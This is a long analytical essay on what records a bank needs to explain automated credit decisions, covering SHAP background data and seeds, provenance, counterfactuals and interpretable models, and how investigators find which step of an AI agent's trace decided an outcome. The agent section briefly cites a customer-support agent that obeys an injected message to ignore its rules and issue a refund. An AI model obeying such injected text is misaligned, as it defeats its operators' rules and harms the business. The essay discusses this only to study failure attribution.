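The definition is still useful because it shows how different the two kinds of ground truth are in practice. A neural network's own calculation is a causal model that its owner knows exactly. Karimi acknowledges that people can't follow billions of steps, so somebody has to group them into larger parts. For small networks, researchers have found many groupings that fit equally well. The true causal model of the outside world, by contrast, is rarely known. Haufe and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Karimi and others that recommending effective changes to a person generally requires perfect knowledge of that model, which observational data alone can't provide.

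In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) think many explanation methods lack a clear meaning, and they doubt that better tests will supply one. They regard an explanation as a statistic of a function. SHAP reduces a complicated model to a few numbers for one input, much as an average reduces a million incomes to one number. People choose between the mean and the median of incomes by knowing what each one measures, not by running a benchmark to find out which is correct. Bordt and colleagues expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to begin with the needs of the people who will use them.

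Bordt and colleagues make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the output, because it is clear which question they answer. Suppose the bank writes that the applicant's score would have reached 0.50 with a debt ratio of 0.30. Anyone with the model and her four inputs can check this by running the model once. If the bank instead writes that her young accounts contributed −0.12, the checker also needs to know which applicants the bank compared her with.

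## What must be recorded to explain a past decision?

Suppose the refused applicant complains six months later, after the bank has retrained its model. If the bank wants to work out afresh why the old model gave her a score of 0.41, it only needs to be able to run that model on her application again. But it might also have to defend its original letter, in which it told her that young accounts had contributed −0.12. For that, it also needs whatever it used to calculate the −0.12.

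### Running the old model again

The bank needs the input exactly as the model received it, which can differ from what is on the application form. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated loan service, built with the UK's data protection regulator, that recorded every step of its decisions. One applicant stated an income of $90,000, but the model received 4.95, the logarithm of that number, so anyone who later entered 90,000 into the stored model would get a meaningless prediction. Preprocessing also changed a job held for "10+ years" to 10, and a credit score range of 700 to 704 to 702.

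The bank should therefore save either the transformed numbers or the original ones with the exact preprocessing code. Saving both sets of numbers is better, since the applicant can only spot a mistake in numbers she recognises. The bank can't rely on collecting the data again. In the simulated case, the credit history and credit score came from outside agencies and were only a few days old when the model used them. Six months later, the agencies would probably return different figures.

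The bank also needs a copy of the model that ran that day and a record of which version scored each application. The simulated service also recorded its Python version, which is sensible because a software update can occasionally change a calculation. With all this, the bank could recompute the score of 0.41, but it should still save the original score, because a different result would show that something in the record is wrong.

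These records explain the prediction, but the decision may also depend on people. The simulated service estimated each borrower's probability of not repaying. It automatically rejected applications above 50%, approved those up to 20%, and sent the rest to a loan officer, played by a program in this demonstration. For one applicant, the probability was 35% and the software recommended approval, but the officer refused the loan. The same could easily happen at a real bank. Even a perfect explanation of the 35% would explain only the recommendation to approve the loan. The record identified the officer, the policy and the documents used in the review, but not the officer's reasons, so nobody could have explained the refusal from it.

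### The applicants in the comparison

To defend the −0.12, the bank must know which applicants it compared her with. A simpler model shows why:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.5 × debt

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 20 − 10 = 10. For a linear model like this one, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the background data. The bank could use everyone who applied last year as the background data, or only the people it approved.

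| Background data | Average income | Average debt | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 45 | 10 | 0.5 × (40 − 45) = −2.5 | −0.5 × (20 − 10) = −5 |
| Approved applicants | 60 | 18 | 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10 | −0.5 × (20 − 18) = −1 |

The main reason for her low score is debt when she is compared with all applicants, and income when she is compared with approved applicants. Both explanations are correct, and both are for the same model, application and score. The totals differ because she scores 7.5 points below the average applicant (17.5) and 11 points below the average approved applicant (21).

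A letter that states only "debt contributed −5" is therefore incomplete, because nobody can tell whether it is true without knowing which background the bank used. These numbers are also a poor basis for choosing between earning more and paying off debt, because an extra $1,000 of income and $1,000 less debt would each raise the applicant's score by 0.5, whatever the background. The bank could tell her this in a counterfactual explanation instead.

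*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives a similar example with a linear model of four inputs. Each input's attribution was exactly what it added to the output when the background was a single row of zeros, but the attributions were drastically different with a background of 100 random rows of values between 0 and 10. A background of zeros would give the loan applicant +20 for income and −10 for debt, so her income, which counted against her in both rows of the table, would count in her favour.

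The bank only has to save the averages of the background data if the model is linear; other models require the rows themselves. Suppose a model deducts one point for any debt above 15, and the applicant owes 20. If everyone in the background data owes 10, nobody else loses the point, so the explanation assigns her debt −1. If half of them owe nothing and half owe 20, the average debt is still 10, but the average deduction is half a point, so the explanation assigns her debt only −0.5.

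An outside auditor has another reason to ask for the rows. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) left a model intact but chose the background sample so that a sensitive feature would look less important. They report that this manipulation could go undetected in a fairness audit. An auditor with only the model and the attributions couldn't reproduce the bank's numbers, and even one who received the sample might not notice the bias. She would be safer drawing her own sample from the bank's full data.

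### Settings and random seeds

Even a bank that always compares applicants with the same population can get different explanations for the same decision. SHAP is slow, so analysts often use a random sample of about 100 rows as the background. The rows picked depend on the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held the trained model fixed and explained the same predictions with five different samples. In their example, Alice has been refused a loan. The top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

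Alice's case is extreme. With the same kind of neural network on the German credit data behind her example, each applicant's top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. On a larger credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the top feature 42.9% of the time, and an improved sampling method reduced this only to 32.0%. The distance between the two sets of scores, another common measure of disagreement, barely reflected these disagreements, because a small change in scores can reorder features of similar importance.

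Recording the seed isn't always enough to repeat a run. SHAP also samples combinations of features when there are too many to consider them all, and Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for this step had no effect in the software they used. The larger credit dataset has only ten features, and the program's budget covered all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the disagreement there probably came from the choice of background rows. A bank that saves those rows and the resulting attributions depends less on the seed.

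Saving the seed lets the bank reproduce the main reason it gave, but another sample might have produced a different one. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much the results vary. In their experiments, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs for one complaint would take less than a minute.

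In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran 100 simulations with 100 background rows and 100 with 1,000, and found that SHAP attributions fluctuated less with the larger samples. SHAP ranked the most and least important features more reliably than those in between.

Another remedy is K-Means, which summarises the background data as a few typical rows. It gave Hwang and colleagues much more stable explanations, but these were relative to the summary rather than the full background data. On the larger credit dataset, they compared the top three features from K-Means with those from the full data. With a decision tree as the model, the two sets differed by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The bank should therefore record how it summarised the background data, and shouldn't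 treat stability as a sign that the explanation matches the one from the full data.

Preprocessing can change an explanation without changing the prediction. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier and the SHAP software fixed but grouped ages into 12 ranges and represented each age by the median of its range. For one person, the size of age's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth, while the prediction stayed the same. A lender worried about an age discrimination lawsuit could choose the ranges to make age look less important, so the record has to include any preprocessing done only for the explanation.

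### What to save and what to recompute

The two tasks need different records.

| Record | To explain the old decision afresh | To check the explanation already sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and preprocessing | Saved | Saved |
| Model version and a copy of the model | Saved | Saved |
| Cutoff and any human review | Saved | Saved if the letter mentions them |
| Explanation method and settings | Chosen now | Saved |
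| Background rows | Chosen now | Saved |
| Random seed | Chosen now | Saved if the method makes random choices |
| Attributions | Computed now | Saved, at least as they appear in the letter |

A bank that loses the input or the model may never be able to explain the decision. If it loses only the background rows, it can choose new ones and produce a true explanation, but this may differ from the one it sent. The bank might now cite income when it cited debt in its letter, and nobody could tell whether the letter was wrong or was based on different background rows.

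The minimum record for one prediction is small. For the original credit model, it consists of the four inputs, the score, a few labels and a copy of the letter. The labels identify the model, the preprocessing, the explanation settings and the background sample, which the bank can store once and use for thousands of decisions. With 100 rows of four inputs, the background sample is only 400 numbers, but it contains other customers' data, which raises privacy questions. The minimum record is much larger for an AI agent that reads documents and calls tools.

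### What machine learning projects log

Many projects seem to log little that would help explain a past decision. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or discussed tools for privacy, fairness, security or explanation. They found 2,937 relevant logging statements (lines of code that write to a log) and classified a sample of 340 by hand.

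| What the statement recorded | Share |
| --- | --- |
| No metric, such as a debugging message | 73.2% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

Forty-seven of the projects used explanation or transparency software, but Foalem and colleagues conclude that logging SHAP values is not part of current practice. They also asked developers whether their logging supported responsible AI and received 12 answers. One developer replied "In no way" and blamed a lack of commitment from management.

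These figures don't show how many real decisions lack the records needed to explain them. The researchers counted lines of code rather than the logs that running systems produce, and public projects may differ from the software banks use. A bank might also keep applications in a database without using a logging statement. Because the researchers were looking for metrics, they might have counted a line that saved an applicant's inputs as "no metric", even though such a line is among the most useful for explaining a decision. The absence of SHAP values matters less than it seems, because anyone with the input, the model and the background data can compute them later. It matters more when the bank has already given a customer one of those values.

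### Writing explanations from records

Records can also supply the content of an explanation. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed documenting how data flows through every system that contributes to a decision, so that people could investigate and challenge the result. Huynh and colleagues used such records to answer questions about decisions made by their simulated loan service. They worked with the regulator's staff to identify 13 kinds of question, such as where the data came from, whether it was up to date and whether a person was involved. The software could answer eight of these kinds. The researchers left out questions about fairness and bias because people don't agree on how to define those terms.

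*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) extends this into a general procedure:

1. Lawyers or other experts write an example of the sentence that a customer should receive.
2. An engineer finds the data the sentence needs and makes sure the system logs them. The record must identify the types of data, link the outcome to whatever influenced it, show who or what was responsible, and describe each step and its timing.
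3. The engineer writes a query that retrieves those data for a particular decision.
4. Software inserts the results into the sentence.

The procedure took about two hours per sentence for a simulated system that allocated school places. The engineers had helped design the method, so newcomers would probably take longer. Twelve staff members from a credit agency and a school admissions team were very positive about the explanations, but they were not the applicants or parents who would receive them.

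The engineers sometimes discovered that the system hadn't captured the data they needed, and had to change what it logged. That is easy in a simulation, but a bank that discovers such a gap after a complaint can't go back and record the missing data, so it has to decide in advance which questions it wants to be able to answer.

In one of the generated sentences, a customer reads that a salary and a late payment "impacted" her credit score. But the query behind it retrieves every credit record linked to the decision, so a salary that went into the calculation would appear even if the model gave it a weight of zero. A more cautious example on the Open Provenance website, which hosts the loan demonstration, attributes an automatic approval to a combination of the application, a credit reference and a credit score. This is accurate, but almost anyone the system approved automatically could receive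 the same sentence.

To find out whether the late payment lowered the score, the bank would have to rerun the model without it or calculate an attribution. But neither method can reveal that a clerk typed in the wrong debt ratio. Huynh and colleagues argue that an explanation of the model alone is unlikely to help ordinary people understand how an organisation reached a decision. They also write that the provenance of a decision is not itself an explanation, since someone still has to extract the relevant parts and put them in a form the reader can use.

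### Whether saved records make a model interpretable

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model meets its interpretability requirement if particular records have been saved. Software engineers like requirements they can check, which is hard with "the model shall be interpretable", so Vonderhaar and colleagues propose replacing it with requirements to save those records. They list 24 kinds of record to choose from. Those about data include the datasets, their sources, the preprocessing, the labels and the chosen features. Those about the model include its parameters, training settings, source code and software environment.

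Their first experiment used a linear regression with one input. The researchers required the training data, test data, preprocessing steps and fitted line to be saved. To check that these records were sufficient, they rebuilt the model in a spreadsheet by removing empty rows, standardising the input and calculating the line of best fit, which matched the original.

Rebuilding the model from its records is a good test of them, and a stronger one than checking that the files exist. But the model was interpretable because it was a straight line, and it would have been just as easy to interpret if nobody had saved the training data. If the researchers had saved the same records for a neural network with 50 million parameters and rebuilt it exactly, nobody could have interpreted the original or the copy.

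Their second experiment used a black-box classifier that predicted whether a person had a high income. This time, the requirements were to save the training and test data, the preprocessing steps, the selected features and a set of counterfactual explanations. The researchers concede that this model "could not be replicated and simulated", but they still count the interpretability requirement as met. They argue that the counterfactuals map out which inputs lead to which prediction. They illustrate this with a sphere, where the classifier predicts a high income for points inside and a low one for points outside.

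A few counterfactuals can't establish a map like that. Each one shows that a particular change flips the prediction for a particular person, and the classifier could behave quite differently between those points. The requirements for this experiment also don't include saving the classifier, although the general list includes a model's parameters. Suppose the bank saved a counterfactual in which a debt ratio of 0.30 would have raised the applicant's score to 0.50, when the true result was 0.46. The records would meet the requirement, but the explanation would be false, and nobody could run the classifier to find the error.

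The software the researchers used in the experiments had no proper place for preprocessing steps, so they had to store them as model parameters, which they acknowledge is incorrect. Checking only that the steps appeared somewhere in the record would not have caught this error.

Vonderhaar and colleagues are more convincing when they say they aim to specify the data that interpretability methods need. Explaining an old decision often requires saving those data, but saving them isn't enough. Their definition of interpretability as understanding the patterns in the data doesn't change this, because someone can store a dataset without understanding it. A better requirement would make someone use the records. For example, an engineer could load the saved model, confirm that the applicant's inputs give a score of 0.41, and then change the debt ratio to 0.30 to check whether the score reaches 0.50.

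## Which explanations need no detailed log?

A loan officer can say why she turned somebody down without knowing what her neurons were doing at the time. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, think much the same is true of software. They are a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists who studied the explanations that American law already requires of people. An AI system could generally provide explanations of this kind, they argue, without anyone knowing "the flow of bits" through it. They therefore treat explanation and transparency as separate things. An explanation in their sense should tell people at least one of the following:

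- which inputs mattered most to the outcome;
- whether a different value for one of those inputs would have led to another outcome;
- why similar cases ended differently, or different cases ended the same way.

Explanations of how an input affected a decision need no detailed log, because anyone who can run the system can change that input and see whether the output changes. To find out whether race affected a refusal, for example, an investigator changes only the applicant's race and runs the system again. If the outcome changes, race played a role, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues think the law needs no further detail. This method also lets the company keep its trade secrets.

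They still recommend that designers store enough data from each decision for someone to reconstruct and probe it later. A doctor can usually give her reasons for a diagnosis long afterwards, perhaps inaccurately, even if she wrote nothing down, but software that deletes its data after each decision can't. For the bank, this would mean storing roughly the minimum record for one prediction: the inputs and a working copy of the right model.

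The investigator also cannot test for race by changing an input, because race is not one of the bank's four inputs. Account age could still act as a stand-in for race. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that nobody can identify stand-ins for a person's age in data that never included it, and they want the law to let designers collect sensitive characteristics only for such tests. The bank would then need to record race, which even a complete log of the model's calculations would not contain.

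### The nearest application that would have succeeded

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what different input would have changed the model's decision. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. Such a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

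To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered application x′ that is close to the real application x but gets the desired score y′. If f is the model, the program minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score, and the second is a penalty for straying from the real application. The program increases λ until the score is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

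d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This distance adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median. The division makes a year of account age comparable with a change in the debt ratio. The distance also tends to favour solutions that are easier to read because they change only one or two inputs.

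Suppose the refused applicant's raw score is −0.364, which the bank's logistic regression converts to a probability of 0.41. A raw score of 0 converts to 0.50, so she needs another 0.364 to reach 0.50. Each extra year of average account age adds 0.182 to the raw score, each reduction of 0.01 in the debt ratio adds 0.0364, and each extra account in good standing adds 0.1. The typical gaps in these three features are 4 years, 0.10 and 2 accounts.

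| Change | Gain in raw score | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average account age from 2 years to 4 | 2 × 0.182 = 0.364 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Debt ratio from 0.40 to 0.30 | 10 × 0.0364 = 0.364 | 0.10/0.10 = 1 |
| Accounts in good standing from 3 to 7 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

Erasing her one late payment would add only 0.2, which isn't enough by itself, so the nearest successful application in the table is the one with older accounts. As with any counterfactual, checking one of these changes requires only her inputs and one run of the old model, not a record of how the model combined the numbers. This would also be true for a neural network. Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactuals for one with 941 weights.

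Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest takes slightly more information, because the typical gaps are calculated from other applicants' data. The choice of distance can greatly affect the result. The 941-weight network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. When Wachter and colleagues used a distance that ignored the different scales of the inputs, the program produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the formula above, it kept the grade averages the same and changed the exam scores.

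The smallest change that would have reversed the bank's decision isn't always the most useful one to tell the applicant about. She can only wait for her accounts to get older, but she may be able to pay off some debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals for this reason. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that the best counterfactual is the one that is easiest for the applicant to act on, and that the bank doesn't know which one that is. The applicant may not know either until she tries. This is a good objection to using counterfactuals as advice, but it doesn't show that they are false explanations of the refusal.

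A more serious limitation is that a counterfactual mentions only some of the factors that mattered. In the law school example, the program changed the race of both Black students to bring their predicted grades up to the average, but never changed the race of a white student. Both results came from the same network, so a white student whose explanation didn't mention race would be wrong to conclude that the network ignored it. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are generally better for finding systematic bias. These statistics require the outcomes of many decisions, but no log of the calculations behind them.

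If the bank retrains its model and the applicant then pays her debt down to a ratio of 0.30, the statement about her refusal is still true, but the new model may refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues mention that a lender could keep using the old model for her, or promise her the loan if she meets the stated condition by a certain date. If the bank never gave her a counterfactual, it needs the old model to produce one. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an organisation must either compute counterfactuals when it makes the decision or archive a copy of the model. Computing them immediately saves storage, but the bank has to guess what she will want to know, and without the old model nobody can answer a different question later or check the answers the bank gave.

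Checking matters most if the applicant thinks the bank invented the figure of 0.30. Wachter and colleagues suggest letting individuals or independent auditors query the model through a software interface, which would have to give access to old versions. The auditor must then trust that the bank has connected the right model. Entering the original application can confirm the score of 0.41, but a substitute model could give this applicant the same score and treat other applications differently. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of which model the bank was using on the day it scored the application. A log of every multiplication wouldn't provide that, since it would come from the same bank.

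*Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2022 panel that included Doshi-Velez, likewise warns that a few probes of a complicated model can be misleading about the whole, just as a small patch of a mountain can look flat. According to the report, this makes it hard to guarantee what process a system followed, especially when the parties are adversaries.

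### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin would rather avoid black boxes when the stakes are high. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong about some inputs, because if it matched the original model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Her argument applies only to explanations that imitate a model, which is what she means by "explanation". The statement that a debt ratio of 0.30 would have raised the score to 0.50 is not of this kind, because it can be exactly right without describing the rest of the model.

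Her alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to be its own explanation. Her main example uses three rules to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool for American courts that uses more than 130 factors.

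For loans, Rudin suggests a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The bank might refuse an applicant if

- her accounts are under three years old on average and she has at least one late payment, or
- she has at least four late payments, or
- her debt ratio is above 0.60.

The refused applicant meets the first condition, so the bank can quote it in the letter. She can compare it with her own credit history without software. Even if the list contained hundreds of conditions, that one would be enough to explain the refusal. The bank needs a record of her inputs and the rules in force that day, but not of the calculation, because anyone can repeat it by checking her inputs against the rules.

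This kind of explanation remains useful after an update, since the letter itself contains the rule. But she can't learn from the rule what would have got her the loan. If her accounts had been older, she might still have met another condition for refusal, so she would need the whole old list to find out.

If someone distrusts the bank, a simple model helps her only if she can see it. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The news organisation ProPublica, which had no access to the formula, built its own approximation of COMPAS and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin argues that this conclusion didn't follow, because the approximation could have used race to stand in for age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Seeing the formula could have resolved the dispute.

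Even a published formula doesn't show that the bank applied it or that a clerk typed in the right numbers. Shorter models leave fewer entries to check. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and their errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

The main objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for tables of meaningful data, and says she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a black box, though she accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, are more worried about losing accuracy. Authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money transfers, and banks say they avoid better detection software partly because they couldn't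 explain it. Rudin's approach seems realistic for a credit score based on four numbers, but is much less realistic for an AI agent that reads payslips and writes letters, because nobody knows how to do that with a short list of rules.

### What a log leaves out

Another argument against detailed logs is that they record what happened but don't explain why. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He argues that showing someone the chain of causes behind a decision doesn't necessarily explain it, because most people couldn't interpret the chain. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes in reply.

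Questions about why a model gave one output rather than another can be easier to answer. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a beetle. An explanation of why it didn't choose "spider" only has to mention that the animal has six legs, and can leave out the eyes and wings. An applicant may ask why a bank's model refused her but accepted her brother. If their applications differ only in account age, then account age is the answer, and nobody needs to know how the model treated the other inputs.

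This argument shows that a log isn't enough for an explanation, but the bank may still need one. It can compare her with her brother only if it still has his application, and answering her might reveal his data. If she asks why she scored 0.41 when the bank's website had estimated 0.55 the day before, the reason could be that a clerk typed a debt ratio of 0.40 instead of 0.25, which would appear only in the history of the form. The records the bank needs therefore depend on which comparison she has in mind, and Miller notes that people often leave this unstated. He also thinks software should keep a simpler model of its own decisions, with a more selective record of events such as detecting a feature or choosing a category.

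After a bank updates its model, an applicant might ask why the bank refused her in March but accepted the same application in June. Logs of the two runs would show two different scores. Someone would have to test both versions to find out which input the new model treats differently.

Selecting a few causes is riskier when the applicant distrusts the bank, because the bank chooses which ones to mention. Its letter could mislead her by truthfully citing a late payment but omitting that her accounts were new, which mattered more. An auditor with the inputs and the model could select the causes independently. This seems a better reason to keep records beyond what the letter requires than any need of the bank's own.

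### Cost and privacy

Beaudouin and colleagues describe logs as one of the most straightforward ways to explain a decision afterwards, but also very costly. They compare logs of AI decisions with the connection records that some countries make telecom operators keep for the police, and suggest that the AI logs could cost much more because of the volume of data. They don't estimate either cost.

The cost of logging depends largely on what is recorded. If the bank's record of a decision takes up a kilobyte, a million decisions take up a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. Cost is therefore a weak objection to keeping four inputs and a version label, though it is a strong one to recording everything. For robots and self-driving cars, Winfield and Jirotka proposed something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the machine's internal state. Beaudouin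 and colleagues report that a car's recorder could hold only the last three hours of driving.

Even small records raise privacy problems. Beaudouin and colleagues note that privacy law generally requires organisations to delete personal data as soon as possible after using them. They give the example of automatic border gates at European airports, which compare a traveller's face with her passport. The system generally shouldn't store personal data, including the reason a face didn't match. A traveller the gate turns away may then be unable to find out why, and researchers will struggle to test whether the gate makes more mistakes with certain skin colours.

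An archived model wouldn't help this traveller much. A loan applicant can usually supply her figures again, but nobody can recreate the camera's image with the same light and angle. If the airport has deleted that image, engineers can test the old software on new pictures of the traveller but can't explain that particular rejection.

Distrust makes the conflict worse, since a traveller who doubts the border agency may want both evidence of what happened and her picture deleted. As a compromise, the agency could give her a digitally signed copy of the image and the match score, then delete its own copy. She could show hers to an auditor, and the signature would reveal any later changes. But this would only help travellers who kept their copies, and the agency would have no records left to check for bias across all travellers. Beaudouin and colleagues would decide how much to log, and for how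 long, by weighing the benefits of explanation against such drawbacks in each case. They consider logging more justified when a system can do more harm.

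## What must be recorded to find which step decided an AI agent's outcome?

Someone can test whether the debt ratio mattered to the bank's credit model by changing the ratio and running the model again. An AI agent is harder to test because it makes a series of choices, and changing one makes it choose again at every later step. Suppose the bank's agent fetches an outdated credit file, reads the payslips, calls the scoring model and refuses the loan. An investigator substitutes the current file and lets the agent continue, and this time it approves the loan. The new file may be the reason, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so the agent might have read the payslips differently the second time and approved the loan even with the old file.

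### What a trace shows by itself

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The trace contains all of this, but the step that issued the refund only carried out an earlier decision, so a developer who blamed that step would fix the wrong thing.

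Asking a language model to read the trace and name the responsible step works poorly. Shah cites the Who&When benchmark, on which the best method picked the right step only about 14% of the time, partly because the traces contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In response, Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete traces (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026). An AI investigator searching these traces found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it lacked the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun the system from suspicious steps raised its accuracy only to 33%.

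This is good evidence for saving each step's input as well as its output. It is weaker evidence about the value of reruns, because the "right" steps were the ones that expert annotators had agreed on. The annotators were also assigning responsibility, so if a later step was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blamed that step. An experiment could correctly identify a different step as the cause and still be marked wrong.

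Counting events across many traces can also mislead. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 9,199 successful attacks in a safety benchmark for agents. Responses from online services delivered 84.9% of them, mostly because the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. The count is therefore weak evidence that agents trust such responses too much.

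*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced an agent's output from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory could cause it to refuse a loan without justifying the refusal. A payslip might fully justify the refusal even though the agent would have refused without it. An ordinary log shows that the agent opened the payslip and what it did next, but not whether the payslip influenced or supported the refusal. Establishing influence requires an experiment, such as replaying the run without the payslip, while establishing support requires comparing the payslip with the claim it is meant to support.

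Wang and colleagues therefore advise against spending more money on finer logs. Recording every token (a word or part of a word) gives an auditor no more information about influence than recording each step, so they would keep one record per step and spend the rest of the budget on replay and human annotation. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, since the inputs that made such a difference in their study belong in a record of each step. According to the survey, there is also no agreed way to measure whether a trace is complete.

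### Three measures of a step's effect

Anyone who experiments on one step has to decide what the later steps should do. Mahale (2026) compares three options in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, which, like his study of circuits in GPT-2, is a single-author preprint. Let y be the outcome of the original run, for example 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The investigator redraws step k many times, each time having the agent choose again from the same information, and E is the average outcome.

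- The total effect with fresh randomness lets the later steps choose again with new random numbers:
 T_fresh(k) = E[outcome | step k redrawn, later steps use new random numbers] − y
- The total effect with the original randomness lets the later steps choose again, but with the random numbers from the original run:
 T_same(k) = E[outcome | step k redrawn, later steps use the original random numbers] − y
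- The direct effect makes the later steps repeat their original actions:
 D(k) = E[outcome | step k redrawn, later actions held fixed] − y

T_same(k) − D(k) is then the part of the effect that the step had by changing what the agent did later.

### A chain of four steps

Mahale tests these measures on an artificial chain of four steps, simple enough to work out by hand. It can be read as a very crude loan agent:

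1. It picks one of two greetings, a₀ = 0 or 1, with equal probability. This never affects the outcome.
2. It retrieves a credit file, which is unfavourable (a₁ = 0) or favourable (a₁ = 1) with equal probability.
3. It picks one of two date formats, a₂ = 0 or 1, which doesn't affect the outcome either.
4. It calls a tool that refuses (a₃ = 0) or approves (a₃ = 1). The software draws a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is below q, a₃ is the same as a₁. Otherwise it is the opposite.

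The outcome is

y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃

With q = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the tool call follows the credit file 90% of the time, and the outcome y is the average of the file and the tool call. One can think of y as the fraction of the requested loan the customer gets. In the original run, the file was favourable, u was 0.77 and the tool call approved, so y = 1.

Suppose the investigator redraws the greeting with fresh randomness. The agent then has to retrieve a file again, and half the time that file is unfavourable. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the greeting gets a score of −0.5. The retrieval gets the same score, although only the retrieval had any influence.

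With the original randomness, a new greeting leads to the same file and the same tool call, so the greeting's effect is 0. If she redraws the retrieval, u is still 0.77 and the tool call matches whichever file is retrieved. The outcome is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.50 and the effect is −0.50. If she instead holds the tool call at approval, the outcome is 1 or 0.5, so it averages 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25.

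| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Later steps held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Date format | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that the greeting and the retrieval tie on every run of this chain when fresh randomness is used, so neither more reruns nor a cutoff for small effects would separate them.

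The tie arises because the investigator compares many reruns with one original run. She could instead compare them with a control group of reruns that keep the original greeting and redraw only what follows. The average outcome is 0.5 whether she keeps the greeting or redraws it, so the greeting has no effect. Redrawing the retrieval lowers the average by 0.45, from 0.95 when she keeps the favourable file to 0.5. This comparison needs no record of the random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ask for control runs with an unaltered history.

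The control group shows how much the file matters on average from that point in the run. An applicant with a complaint may instead want to know what would have happened in her own case if the random draws at every other step had stayed the same. To find out, the investigator needs the original random draws.

### When the decisive step scores zero

Reusing the original randomness can also hide a decisive step. About one time in ten, the tool call's decision contradicts the credit file. Suppose the file was favourable but u was 0.95, so the tool call refused and y was 0.5. If the investigator redraws the retrieval and gets an unfavourable file, the same u makes the tool call approve, and y is again 0.5. The retrieval's effect is exactly zero because the file's direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel out. With the tool call held at refusal, an unfavourable file would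 lower y from 0.5 to 0, which gives a direct effect of −0.25.

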